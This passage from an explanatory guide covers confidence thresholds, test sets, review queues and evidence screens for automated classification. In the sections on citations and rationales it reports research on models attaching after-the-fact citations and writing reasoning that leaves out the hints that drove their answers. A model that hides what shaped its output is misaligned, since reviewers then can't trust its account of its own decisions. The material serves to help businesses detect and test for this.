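4. Run the frozen system once on the test set and compare the upper bound with the limit.
5. Run it beside the existing process before it acts on anything.

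The test set can be used only once because each further attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a business tests 20 unrelated versions of its system, each with a true error rate right at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If the frozen system fails, the business can go back to the calibration set, but it needs new cases for the next test.

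Near-copies can also spoil the test. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) checked a collection of 117,546 plant photographs already divided into training, validation and test folders. They found 8,672 pairs of duplicates or near-duplicates, of which 3,233 crossed the folders, so a model could be tested on a photograph almost identical to one it was trained on. They divided the collection again, keeping each group of copies together. Forwarded emails, rescanned invoices and monthly statements from one account cause the same problem for businesses. Lonkar recommends dividing the data by customer, supplier or document template, and also testing on a later period than the one used to build the system.

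In the last step, which Lonkar calls shadow mode, the software labels live cases while the staff work as before, without seeing its labels. The business can check whether the automation rate matches the one from the test. A large difference suggests that the live cases differ from the test cases. An experienced person can also settle the cases where software and staff disagree. That check should include some cases where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

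### Why zero errors do not prove a zero rate

If the true error rate is η, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − η)ⁿ. For a confidence level of 95%, this chance must be at most α = 0.05:

(1 − η)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − η), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − η)

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the business needs 2,995 cases without an error, since ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = 2,994.2. After n cases with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Only automated cases count towards n. If the shop automates half of its emails, it has to label about 6,000 emails or sample only from those above the threshold.

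A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of 2,995 cases without an error is only 22%. At 0.01%, the chance is still only 74%. A business that plans to allow one error needs about 4,740 cases. Testing several limits also takes more cases, because five separate tests at 95% confidence don't give 95% confidence in all five results together. One remedy is to run each test at 99%, which takes 4,603 cases without an error for each limit.

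Researchers sometimes report results at error limits that their samples are too small to test well. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of AI-written peer reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that a detector may wrongly flag one human review in a thousand. Their detector found 76% of the AI-written reviews at that setting, and the next best found 61%. But they tested on a fifth of their papers, which would contain about 610 human reviews. One wrong flag in 610 would exceed 0.1%, so a detector could meet the limit only by making none. Even zero wrong flags would only show that the true rate is below about 0.5%.

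### Invoices that fail together

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so if the software mistakes the delivery date for the due date on one, it will probably do so on the others. Suppose a test set has 3,000 invoices, 30 from each of 100 suppliers, and the software gets all of them right. If a supplier's invoices are always either all right or all wrong, the test has only 100 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 3%, compared with the 0.1% the formula would give for 3,000 independent cases.

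Real invoices fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians multiply the sample size by

1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within a group

With 30 invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so 2,995 cases become about 11,700. This is only a rough guide for rare errors, because a business that has seen no errors can't estimate their correlation. A test set is better with more suppliers and fewer invoices from each. Lonkar suggests calculating a confidence interval by resampling whole suppliers instead of single invoices. A new supplier with an unfamiliar layout may still do worse than any in the sample, so it makes sense to report results for known and new layouts separately.

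### Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test

Two methods set a threshold using calibration cases and provide a statistical guarantee for it. Neither requires calibrated scores or knowledge of how the model works.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed the first in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It requires a loss for each case that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold rises. The automated error rate doesn't qualify, since it sometimes goes up. The shop can instead give each email a loss of 1 if software would act on a wrong label and 0 otherwise, including when the email goes to a person. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

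(automated errors + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 1,000 calibration emails and a limit of 2%, the shop can allow 19 automated errors, because (19 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) is just under 2%. The added 1s allow for the possibility that the next email is an error. A threshold of 0.9 gave 14 errors and 0.7 gave 54, so the chosen threshold is between the two.

The limit applies to errors as a share of all emails, not just the automated ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. With a single set of 1,000 emails, the true error rate would exceed 2% nearly half the time, though usually not by much.

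*Learn then Test* (2021), by some of the same researchers, gives a stronger guarantee and applies directly to the automated error rate. For each candidate threshold, the shop assumes the true error rate equals the 2% limit and calculates the chance of seeing as few errors as it did. It starts with the highest threshold and moves down in an order fixed beforehand. It stops at the first threshold where that chance is above 5% and uses the one before it.

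| Threshold | Automated emails | Errors | Observed rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 57% |

The shop would choose 0.95. The procedure picks a threshold with a true error rate above 2% in at most 5% of calibration sets. It can choose one of these thresholds only if the highest of them passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The shop therefore doesn't have to make the test stricter as it tries more thresholds, as it would if it tested 100 thresholds in no particular order and kept the best.

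A business with a firm limit on wrong automatic actions should prefer Learn-then-Test, although it automates fewer cases. Conformal risk control suits a business that recalibrates often or runs many similar workflows and cares about the average across them. A test set is still worth keeping with either method, because the guarantee accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for duplicates, wrong reference labels or mistakes in the code.

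Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, so the next email could just as well have been one of the thousand calibration emails. The binomial calculation in the table assumes that the cases are independent and come from one unchanging source. A product recall or a new kind of fraud breaks both assumptions, so the 2% guarantee no longer holds.

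### When reviewers can't take every case

At a threshold of 0.95, half of the shop's emails go to reviewers. If 1,000 emails arrive each day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take almost 42 hours a day. Five reviewers working seven hours each can do 420 reviews a day. The other 80 emails wait, and after a five-day week the queue holds 400.

Lonkar requires a threshold to satisfy every error limit and keep the share of reviewed cases, or the hours they take, within the review team's capacity. If no threshold does both, the system isn't ready to act alone under that policy, and the business shouldn't relax the threshold after looking at the test errors.

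Suppose the shop lowers the threshold to automate the 80 highest-scoring emails among those waiting for review, and four of them have wrong labels. The calibration set would then have 8 errors in 580 automated emails, an observed rate of 1.4%. A true rate of 2% would produce 8 or fewer errors about 18% of the time, so the shop could no longer claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. With five times as many labelled emails and the same observed error rate (40 errors in 2,900), the lower threshold would pass. In this case, a few weeks of extra labelling could save 80 reviews a day.

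If the lower threshold fails even with more data, the shop can add reviewers, let less urgent emails wait, or make reviews faster. The existing team could review all 500 emails if each took 4.2 minutes. The shop can also take software out of part of the process, for example by asking customers to choose their reason for writing from a list. Letting the software handle the emails reviewers can't get to, without a check, makes sense only if the error limit was really a cost target.

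### The riskiest case may not be the best one to check

When costs can guide the queue, the business has to decide which cases deserve its limited reviews. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue against simply taking the answers most likely to be wrong. They rank them by

review value = risk of error × correctability × impact ÷ review cost

Correctability (the paper's term is "intervention affordance") is high when the evidence points to one definite correction, such as a number in a table, and low when a reviewer would have to work out what a vague claim should have said.

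The test used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both filled nearly the whole queue with wrong answers, leaving about 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But the evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors in the queue ranked by risk, compared with about 102 in the queue ranked by review value. As a result, 88% of all errors remained uncorrected with the risk ranking and 72% with the review-value ranking.

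The experiment illustrates the argument but is weak evidence of how large the gain would be in practice. Park and colleagues created five types of error, set the correctability of each type by hand, and used fixed rules tied to those types to decide which errors counted as corrected. No human reviewers took part. The scoring gives no credit for blocking a wrong answer without correcting it, although a business might value that highly. When they weighted errors by impact, the queue ranked by review value left 67% unreviewed, compared with 55% for the queue ranked by risk. Raising the hand-set correctability values by 0.2 also removed the advantage of ranking by review value.

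For classifications, the costs from the shop's two workflows give a simpler version:

value of a review = (1 − p) × (1 − m) × L

A review prevents an expected loss of (1 − p) × (1 − m) × L, where p is the probability that the label is right, m is the share of errors that reviewers miss and L is the loss from an error. If m is 0.3, reviewing an email that software would forward to a team, with p = 0.80 and L = $20, prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 × $20 = $2.80. Reviewing an email that would trigger a refund, with p = 0.95 and L = $200, prevents 0.05 × 0.7 × $200 = $7. The refund email is more valuable to check, even though its label is a quarter as likely to be wrong and even if its review takes twice as long. If the information needed to decide a case is missing, m is close to 1 and a review is worth almost nothing until someone obtains that information.

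### Labels and customer groups behind the average

A threshold can meet its limit overall and still do badly on one label. The shop's 700 automated emails might break down like this:

| Assigned label | Automated emails | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 400 | 3 | 0.8% |
| Delivery question | 260 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Duplicate charge | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 700 | 14 | 2% |

The business should also count errors by the correct label. The table shows how often the duplicate-charge process starts by mistake, but not how many customers with a duplicate charge ended up in another process.

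A higher threshold for "duplicate charge" might solve the problem, but the shop has too few cases to tell. Even if all 40 classifications had been correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 7%. To show a rate below 2%, the shop would need 149 automated emails with that label and no errors. Some classes in Ahmed and Abbas's final collection of plant photographs also had little data. Fifteen of the 120 classes had fewer than 20 test images, and in a class with four images, a single error changes the accuracy by 25 percentage points.

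The shop could pick more duplicate-charge emails from its archive for labelling. When it then calculates the overall error rate, it has to weight each label by its normal share of the emails. Until it has enough duplicate-charge cases, it's safer to send all emails given that label to people and keep one threshold for the rest. Separate thresholds are worthwhile once each label has enough cases to test its own.

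A threshold may affect customer groups differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied five image and text datasets and found that automating only confident cases can widen differences in accuracy between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model answered fewer cases. The effect was strongest where a model relied on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but is misleading for one group.

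Suppose a model decides whether an email is a complaint and relies mostly on angry wording. The shop's 100 business customers complain politely.

| Group | Emails | Right without a threshold | Automated at 0.9 | Right among those automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 900 | 90% | 700 | 98% |
| Business customers | 100 | 45% | 40 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 85.5% | 740 | 94.6% |

Average accuracy rises by nine points, but accuracy for the business customers falls because the model is most confident when it wrongly answers "no" to the politest complaints. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric, regularly shaped distributions of confidence, a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if the model is right on more than half of that group's cases and lowers it if the model is right on fewer. A separate, higher threshold for the business customers would therefore reduce their accuracy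 further, so the shop has to send their emails to people or improve the model. In the same study, models trained to be about equally accurate across groups became more accurate in every group as they answered fewer cases.

*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu et al., 2021) showed that raising the threshold helps every group if a given score corresponds to the same chance of being correct in each group. A business can check this by drawing a reliability diagram for each group. If a group's scores are too high but still rank its cases well by their chance of being correct, a separate correction or threshold can help, provided the group has enough labelled cases. Separate thresholds for groups defined by a trait such as ethnicity or age can raise legal questions.

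### The statistics office that measured its own coders

All these limits assume the existing human process stays as it is. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measured its coders' accuracy and used it as the benchmark for its thresholds. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) estimated that coding the roughly 300,000 injury reports the bureau received each year took about 25,000 hours, before any checking. Coders had to choose among about 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for the source of an injury.

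The Bureau drew 1,000 past cases and hid their codes. Three experts from different regions coded each case independently, and national experts settled the disagreements. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that the regional experts agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time on average. The Bureau could use the experts' final codes to score both its models and the codes its staff had originally assigned and reviewed.

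Measure tried every threshold between 0 and 100% to find the one with the best overall quality. For each, he took the model's code for cases above the threshold and the human code for the rest, then compared the combined set with the experts' codes. This rule automates cases in a range of scores if the model is right more often than the staff on those cases. It can allow software to act at 60% confidence, which an ordinary error limit would forbid.

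The table compares the accuracy figures from the 2017 paper with the automated shares in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

| Coding task | Staff right | Logistic regression right | Neural network right | Automated 2016 | Automated 2019 | Automated 2022 | Automated 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 75% | 90% | 83% | 89% |
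| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 70% | 94% | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% | 68% | 91% | 95% | 82% |
| Source of injury | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% | 25% | 71% | 92% | 84% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% | 14% | 73% | 93% | 81% |

The accuracy figures cover all 1,000 cases, with no threshold applied. Even the neural network was wrong on 30% of the event codes, so a conventional error limit on the whole task would have ruled it out. But the staff were wrong on 48%, so sending every case to them would have produced more errors.

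The comparison depends on what counts as an error. Measure also scored only the first two digits of each code, which give the broad category. Scored this way, the staff were right on 82.1% of events and logistic regression on 81.4%, and the staff were slightly ahead on sources too. With 1,000 cases, these differences are too small to show which was more accurate, but they suggest that much of the model's lead came from distinctions within the broad categories. A business should count errors at the level of detail that changes what it does with the case.

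The test cases also date from 2011, and a threshold chosen on 1,000 cases looks slightly better on those cases than it will on new ones. The Bureau reduced the risk by using the software only for review at first (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*) and then automating the tasks over several years. It didn't start automating event codes, the hardest for both staff and models, until 2016. In 2023 the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury codes and had to convert the old training data to match. The automated share fell that year in all the injury tasks but rose for occupation, which uses different codes, so the new injury codes probably caused the drop.

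France's statistics office, INSEE, also used its existing system as the standard when it automated occupation coding for the census. Two people labelled each of about 100,000 answers, and a third settled disagreements. *Machine learning for coding occupations in the census* reports that the new process, which combines a list of job titles with a trained model, could match or exceed the old system's accuracy.

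Matching human accuracy is a reasonable standard for statistics, where many small mistakes partly cancel out in the totals. It's less convincing for refunds or claims, where each mistake affects a customer. If a shop's staff get 5% of refunds wrong, a model with the same error rate meets the standard, but the shop may have good reason to want fewer errors from both.

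## What evidence to show a reviewer and where it comes from

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on what their screen shows. Suppose a home insurer's model reads a forty-page claim file and labels it "burst pipe", which the policy covers, with a score of 0.82. As evidence, the screen shows a sentence from the customer's letter on page 4: "A pipe under the kitchen sink burst on 3 March." Before she accepts the label, the reviewer has to establish four things:

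1. The letter is in the file and contains that sentence.
2. The sentence says what the model claims, including the date and place.
3. The policy's definition of "burst pipe" covers what happened.
4. Nothing else in the file points to a different label.

This claim fails the fourth check because a plumber reports on page 31 that the pipe had corroded and dripped for months, which makes the case a "gradual leak" that the policy excludes. The quotation is genuine, but a reviewer who read only the quotation would pay the claim.

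### What each item on the screen can expose

| Item | Error it can expose | Error it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passage or image region | A misread or invented detail | A contrary passage elsewhere in the file |
| Governing rule | A label whose conditions the case doesn't meet | A false statement about the case |
| Similar past cases | A label that departs from earlier decisions | A mistake that staff made in those decisions too |
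| Alternative labels | A close competitor the reviewer hadn't considered | A correct label that is missing from the list |
| Model's rationale | A false fact or a misapplied rule, if the reviewer checks it | An influence on the label that the rationale leaves out |
| Score | A case from a group with many errors | Which case in the group is wrong, and why |

The passage and the rule are most useful together. To judge the claim, a reviewer needs both the plumber's report and the policy's exclusion of gradual leaks. Policies change, so the screen should show the rule that applied on the date of the case.

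Software can find similar past cases by turning each case into a list of numbers and looking for the closest lists. The closest case with a different label is also worth showing, because the difference between the two may be what the reviewer has to check. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) estimated how much information several kinds of explanation could give an ideal decision-maker about a disease in a chest X-ray task. Similar cases were more informative than scores for the importance of each input, but both were much less informative than the patient's own data.

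Highlighting the region of an image that a model relied on can show that it was the wrong region, such as a mark outside the lung in a lung cancer diagnosis. The diagnosis may still be right, so the reviewer has to examine the whole image anyway.

### Quotations matched against the source

Software can do the first of the reviewer's four checks by searching the source for the quoted words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept a quotation if it matches the cited section character for character, differs only in details such as capitals or symbols, or omits words in the middle and marks the gap with an ellipsis.

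The screen should show the full sentence around every quotation, because a model may leave out words that matter. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, reports that one language model often joined the opening words of a provision to a later subparagraph and dropped the text between them. A plain text search would flag such a quotation as invented, so *GRACE* has a separate category for quotations whose parts all occur in the source. If a policy reads "We cover water damage from pipes, except gradual leaks, up to $20,000", a model could drop the exception and quote "We cover water damage from pipes … up to $20,000" without inventing a word.

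Fuzzy matching, which accepts quotations that are nearly right, helps with scanned text but can miss a small change that reverses the meaning. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that compares research papers with earlier work. It lines up the words of a quotation with those of the source and calculates

similarity = 2 × matching words ÷ (words in the quotation + words in the source passage)

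If the source reads "refunds are not available after 30 days", a quotation that drops "not" reverses the meaning, but six words still match and the similarity is 2 × 6 ÷ (6 + 7) = 0.92. For rules and amounts, a business should therefore require an exact match, ignoring only differences in spacing or capitals. The system's software withdraws a claim that an earlier paper refutes a new paper's novelty if the supporting quotation fails the check. An insurer could similarly send every case with a failed quotation to a person, whatever the score.

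### Regions on a page

On a scanned document, the evidence is usually a box around the relevant text. Text-recognition software can record each word's position as it reads the page. A model that works directly from the image may instead generate the box's coordinates along with its answer, and the coordinates can be wrong even when the answer is right.

*ExStrucTiny* (2026) measured how well models locate the values they extract from document images. The best model at finding pages named the right one 84.3% of the time, and the best model at drawing boxes had an average overlap of 14.4% with the correct box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that contains the value but is twice as large as necessary scores 50%, and a reviewer would still find the value at once. A box one line too low scores zero and may point to another customer's payment.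 The average doesn't distinguish between these errors, but at 14.4% many boxes must have been far off.

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti et al., 2026) tested 16 models on answering questions about documents and locating the text block, table or picture that supported each answer. Without special training, even models with more than 30 billion parameters rarely scored above 35% for location. Training on examples with the correct evidence boxed raised the scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by more than 20 points, so a business that runs its own model may be able to improve its location accuracy with similar training.

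Lonkar proposes two measures that a business can calculate from a labelled sample. Evidence coverage is the share of required fields that have a valid link to a region, and evidence precision is the share of links that point to the right region. If 18 of an invoice's 20 required fields have links and 15 of those links are right, coverage is 90% and precision is 83%.

### Attribution computed after the decision

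Software can also estimate which part of a document a model's answer depends on. De Grandis and colleagues used such a method to build their collection. They cover one element of the page at a time and measure how much less likely the model is to give the same answer:

attribution = average ln(token probability with the full page) − average ln(token probability with the element covered)

Suppose an invoice model gives each token of its answer "$480" a probability of 0.90. Covering the "total due" line lowers each token's probability to 0.30, so the line's attribution is ln(0.90) − ln(0.30) = 1.10. Covering the supplier's address lowers it only to 0.89, for an attribution of 0.01. The software would therefore highlight the "total due" line.

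This method requires an extra run of the model for every element, and it works poorly when the same fact appears twice. If the total is also in the summary box, the model can still read one when the other is covered, so neither gets a high attribution. De Grandis and colleagues discarded pages with unclear results, and human checkers judged more than 95% of the remaining attributions correct in some of the source collections. A live system would probably do worse because it can't discard difficult invoices.

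A high attribution also doesn't prove the answer is right. If the model mistakes the subtotal for the total, the method will highlight the subtotal.

### Retrieved passages

For longer files, software can search for relevant passages and show them with the label. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), the software searched each article for the three paragraphs that best matched the field name and the model's answer, using a standard method that gives more weight to rare words.

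This kind of search tends to return passages that resemble the answer, even when the answer is wrong. A search for "burst pipe" would find the customer's letter and perhaps the policy's paragraph on burst pipes, but the plumber's report, which describes corrosion and dripping, might rank too low to appear. The insurer can reduce this risk by also searching for the next most likely label and showing both sets of results.

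The review screen should show the source passages rather than only link to them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time.

### How often citations support the claims

Zhang and colleagues had 14 language models answer 222 invented questions about heart disease and diabetes from four medical guidelines, with a quotation for every claim. Software checked the quotations, and another language model judged whether they supported every part of the claim. These are the results for four of the models:

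| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Fully supported after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 almost never misquoted its sources, but its quotations usually covered only part of a claim. For example, if it wrote that a pipe burst on 3 March and ruined the floor, the quotation might mention only the pipe. The last column shows the results when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. Those sections fully supported most of Opus 5's claims, but a reviewer who saw only the model's own quotations would have had to look for the rest of the evidence.

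The test was strict, since the judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, and each quotation counted only for the sentence just before it. Insurance files and invoices may also give different results from medical guidelines. But so many more quotations were genuine than sufficient that a business shouldn't use the share of matched quotations as a measure of support.

Models that search the web also often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports by 14 models. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, well below its score with the medical guidelines. When its limit on searches and other tool calls was raised from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell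 from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. A classifier that works from one case file and one set of rules avoids much of this problem.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are invented. Software can check whether a cited page or document exists, but deciding whether it supports a claim takes judgement, and automatic checkers disagree about it.

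Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five citation checkers on the same answers. The checkers flagged between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported. On scientific claims that people had labelled, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported citations but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest accepted only 25% of the supported citations but caught 97% of the unsupported ones. A vendor's claim that 97% of its citations are supported therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker and its error rates.

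Goo and colleagues suggest setting the checker's threshold using citations that people have found to be unsupported. For example, a business with 99 such citations would sort them by the checker's support score, from lowest to highest, and use the 90th score as the threshold. If the software flags every citation at or below that score, it has at least a 90% chance of catching a new unsupported citation. Like the guarantees for automation thresholds, this one assumes that new citations resemble the old ones. It doesn't limit how many supported citations the software flags by mistake.

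### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, where the model generates an answer from what it learned in training and then attaches a passage that fits. They found it in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a stricter control and found it in about one in seven citations for questions based on Wikipedia. Models trained further with rewards for right answers did no better than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

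How the model arrived at a label may not matter for the case on the screen. If the plumber's report proves a gradual leak, the reviewer can accept the label. It matters when a manager uses citations to predict how the model will behave on other cases. A model that predicts "gradual leak" from the customer's postcode could cite the plumber's report every time, then fail when the insurer starts selling policies in a new region.

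### Why a rationale may not describe what drove the label

A model's rationale may also fail to show why it chose a label. If the model writes the label first, the rationale can't have influenced it. If the model reasons first, the label depends on both the reasoning and the prompt, so a detail in the prompt can affect the label without appearing in the reasoning.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is B". When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hints they used only 1% to 20% of the time. Young's 2026 test of 12 models with published parameters gave faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the score better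 than model size did.

Disclosure may also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rates vary so much between models and tests that none can serve as an estimate for a particular business.

In a claim file, the hint might be a call handler's note, such as "Sounds like a burst pipe to me." The model could follow the note and then write a rationale that mentions only the date and the damaged floor. The insurer can test for this by running a sample of cases with and without such notes. If the label changes, the note influenced it, even if the rationale doesn't mention it.

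Irons and colleagues' experiment shows that a persuasive rationale can reveal little about the original decision. They deliberately created wrong answers and then prompted a language model to justify each one. The model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, but when it followed the instruction, its justification had nothing to do with how the answer was produced.

Reviewers can still use a rationale as a list of statements to check. For example, if the rationale is "The policy covers this because the leak was sudden," the reviewer knows to check how long the pipe leaked.

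### Genuine quotations that support the wrong label

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a film review that a model labels as positive. The model highlights praise for the special effects and the theme, but the writer goes on to criticize the characters and calls the film terrible. A quotation match and a support check would both miss the error, because the highlighted sentences appear in the review and are positive.

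Asking the model for the strongest passage against its label can help, as can showing evidence for the two most likely labels side by side. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that links between claims and sources should reveal contradictions. But the model that missed the plumber's report when choosing the label may miss it again when looking for contrary evidence, so an empty field for opposing evidence doesn't prove that there is none.

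Labels that depend on an absence, such as "no earlier damage", are harder still to support with evidence because no passage can prove them. The screen can list the documents that the software searched and those it couldn't read, such as a blurred survey, so the reviewer can see where an undetected problem could be.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Their main example is a maze. It takes a long search to find out whether there is a way through, but if the model draws a path, a person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation of how the model searched would not help.

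The argument can be put as a calculation. Let t be the time to decide a case from scratch, v the time to check the evidence and p the probability that the label is right. If the check is conclusive and the reviewer starts from scratch only when it fails, the average time is

v + (1 − p) × t

Showing evidence saves reviewers time on average when checking a label takes less time than classifying the claim from scratch multiplied by the share of labels that are right. If a claim takes 30 minutes from scratch, a check takes 4 minutes and 85% of labels are right, the average is 4 + 0.15 × 30 = 8.5 minutes, because the reviewer has to redo the 15% that are wrong. If the evidence can't settle the question, the reviewer either reads the file anyway, which brings the total to 34 minutes, or accepts the label without knowing whether it is right.

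Conclusive evidence can make even a poor model useful. In an example by Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a model that is right 10% of the time. If the evidence always lets the person tell when the model is right, together they are right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

Many checks can support an answer but can't refute it. A bad quotation doesn't prove that a label is wrong, just as an invalid path through a maze doesn't prove that there is no valid one. The evidence also has to fit the question. To find the nearest of three exits, a person needs the shortest path to each. A reviewer choosing between three labels also needs evidence on all three.

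Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task to support the argument. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it did better even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, after the studies' results had been published.

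Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute the conclusion. They argue that an explanation computed from the case and the model's answer gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, but can help real people use information they would otherwise miss, even if it doesn't reveal the right answer. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about handwritten forms can prompt the reviewer to read a form closely, even though it doesn't verify anything about that particular form.

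Researchers disagree about whether highlights help reviewers, partly because they measure different things. In an experiment with fake hotel reviews that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, highlighted words raised people's accuracy by about ten percentage points, although highlights can't prove that a review is fake. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because people working with the model still did no better than the better of the two alone. An insurer that has to keep a person in the process may value any improvement in accuracy. But if it wants to save review time, Fok and Weld's argument is more useful, because a warning to read closely makes the reviewer take longer.

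### A payment in brackets read as income

The payroll payment in Lonkar's earlier example, which the software recorded as money received, shows how evidence can make a check both quick and conclusive. Lonkar proposes giving the reviewer an evidence packet. Its main items could look like this, with an invented score:

| Item | Content | What it tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Source crop | Image of the payroll row | The amount is in brackets |
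| Exact text | "(480,000.00)" | The software read the digits and brackets correctly |
| Converted value | +480,000.00 | The software dropped the negative sign |
| Column | Debit | The amount should be money paid out |
| Running balance | 2,610,250.00 before, 2,130,250.00 after | The account fell by 480,000.00, so the money went out |
| Score | 0.98 | Nothing about this error |

The crop and the exact text match, which rules out a reading error. Comparing the exact text with the converted value shows where the mistake probably happened. This is why Lonkar stores the text and the value separately, along with the interpretation of the amount as a debit or credit. If the screen showed only the converted value and the score, the reviewer would see a plausible number with a high confidence score.

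The brackets and the column raise suspicion but don't quite settle the matter. Some statements put every withdrawal in brackets, while on others a bracketed amount in a debit column could be a reversed payment, which means that money came back. The running balance decides between the two:

2,610,250.00 − 480,000.00 = 2,130,250.00

With the software's value, the new balance would be 3,090,250.00, which is 960,000.00 more than the printed balance. The difference is exactly twice the payment, as expected when the payment's sign is wrong.

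Software can do this subtraction for every row before a person sees the statement. It has to read both balances from the page, because a balance calculated from the extracted amounts would match those amounts even if they were wrong. A mismatch can also come from a misread balance or a mistake in the statement itself, so the software shouldn't change the sign automatically. In Lonkar's design, a failed check sends the record to a person, who must confirm the text, correct the sign or mark the source as ambiguous before the software can post the payment.

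## What experiments show about evidence, explanations and displayed confidence

A screen that helps a reviewer catch one error, as the running balance does for the misread payroll payment, may mislead her on other cases. To measure both effects, researchers compare people who see a display with people who work without it, and separate the cases by whether the model was right. A good display raises people's accuracy where the model was right and doesn't lower it where the model was wrong:

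benefit = accuracy with the display − accuracy without it, on cases the model got right

harm = accuracy without the display − accuracy with it, on cases the model got wrong

The effect on all reviewed cases depends on s, the share of them that the model got right:

overall change = s × benefit − (1 − s) × harm

Suppose a display raises people's accuracy by 10 points on cases the model gets right and lowers it by 20 points on cases the model gets wrong. If the model is right on 90% of cases, overall accuracy rises by 9 − 2 = 7 points. If it is right on 60%, accuracy falls by 8 − 6 = 2 points. A confidence threshold takes the confident cases out of the review queue, so the model is right less often on the cases that reviewers see. A display that improved accuracy in a test on all cases can therefore reduce it in the queue.

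For a reviewer who only accepts or rejects labels, accuracy on wrong labels is the share of errors she catches, or 1 − m in the cost formulas. Surveys of trust can't replace this measurement. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. The rate at which people agree with the model, a measure listed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), isn't enough either, because it can be high when the labels are good or when nobody checks them.

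### Quotations with and without the model's verdict

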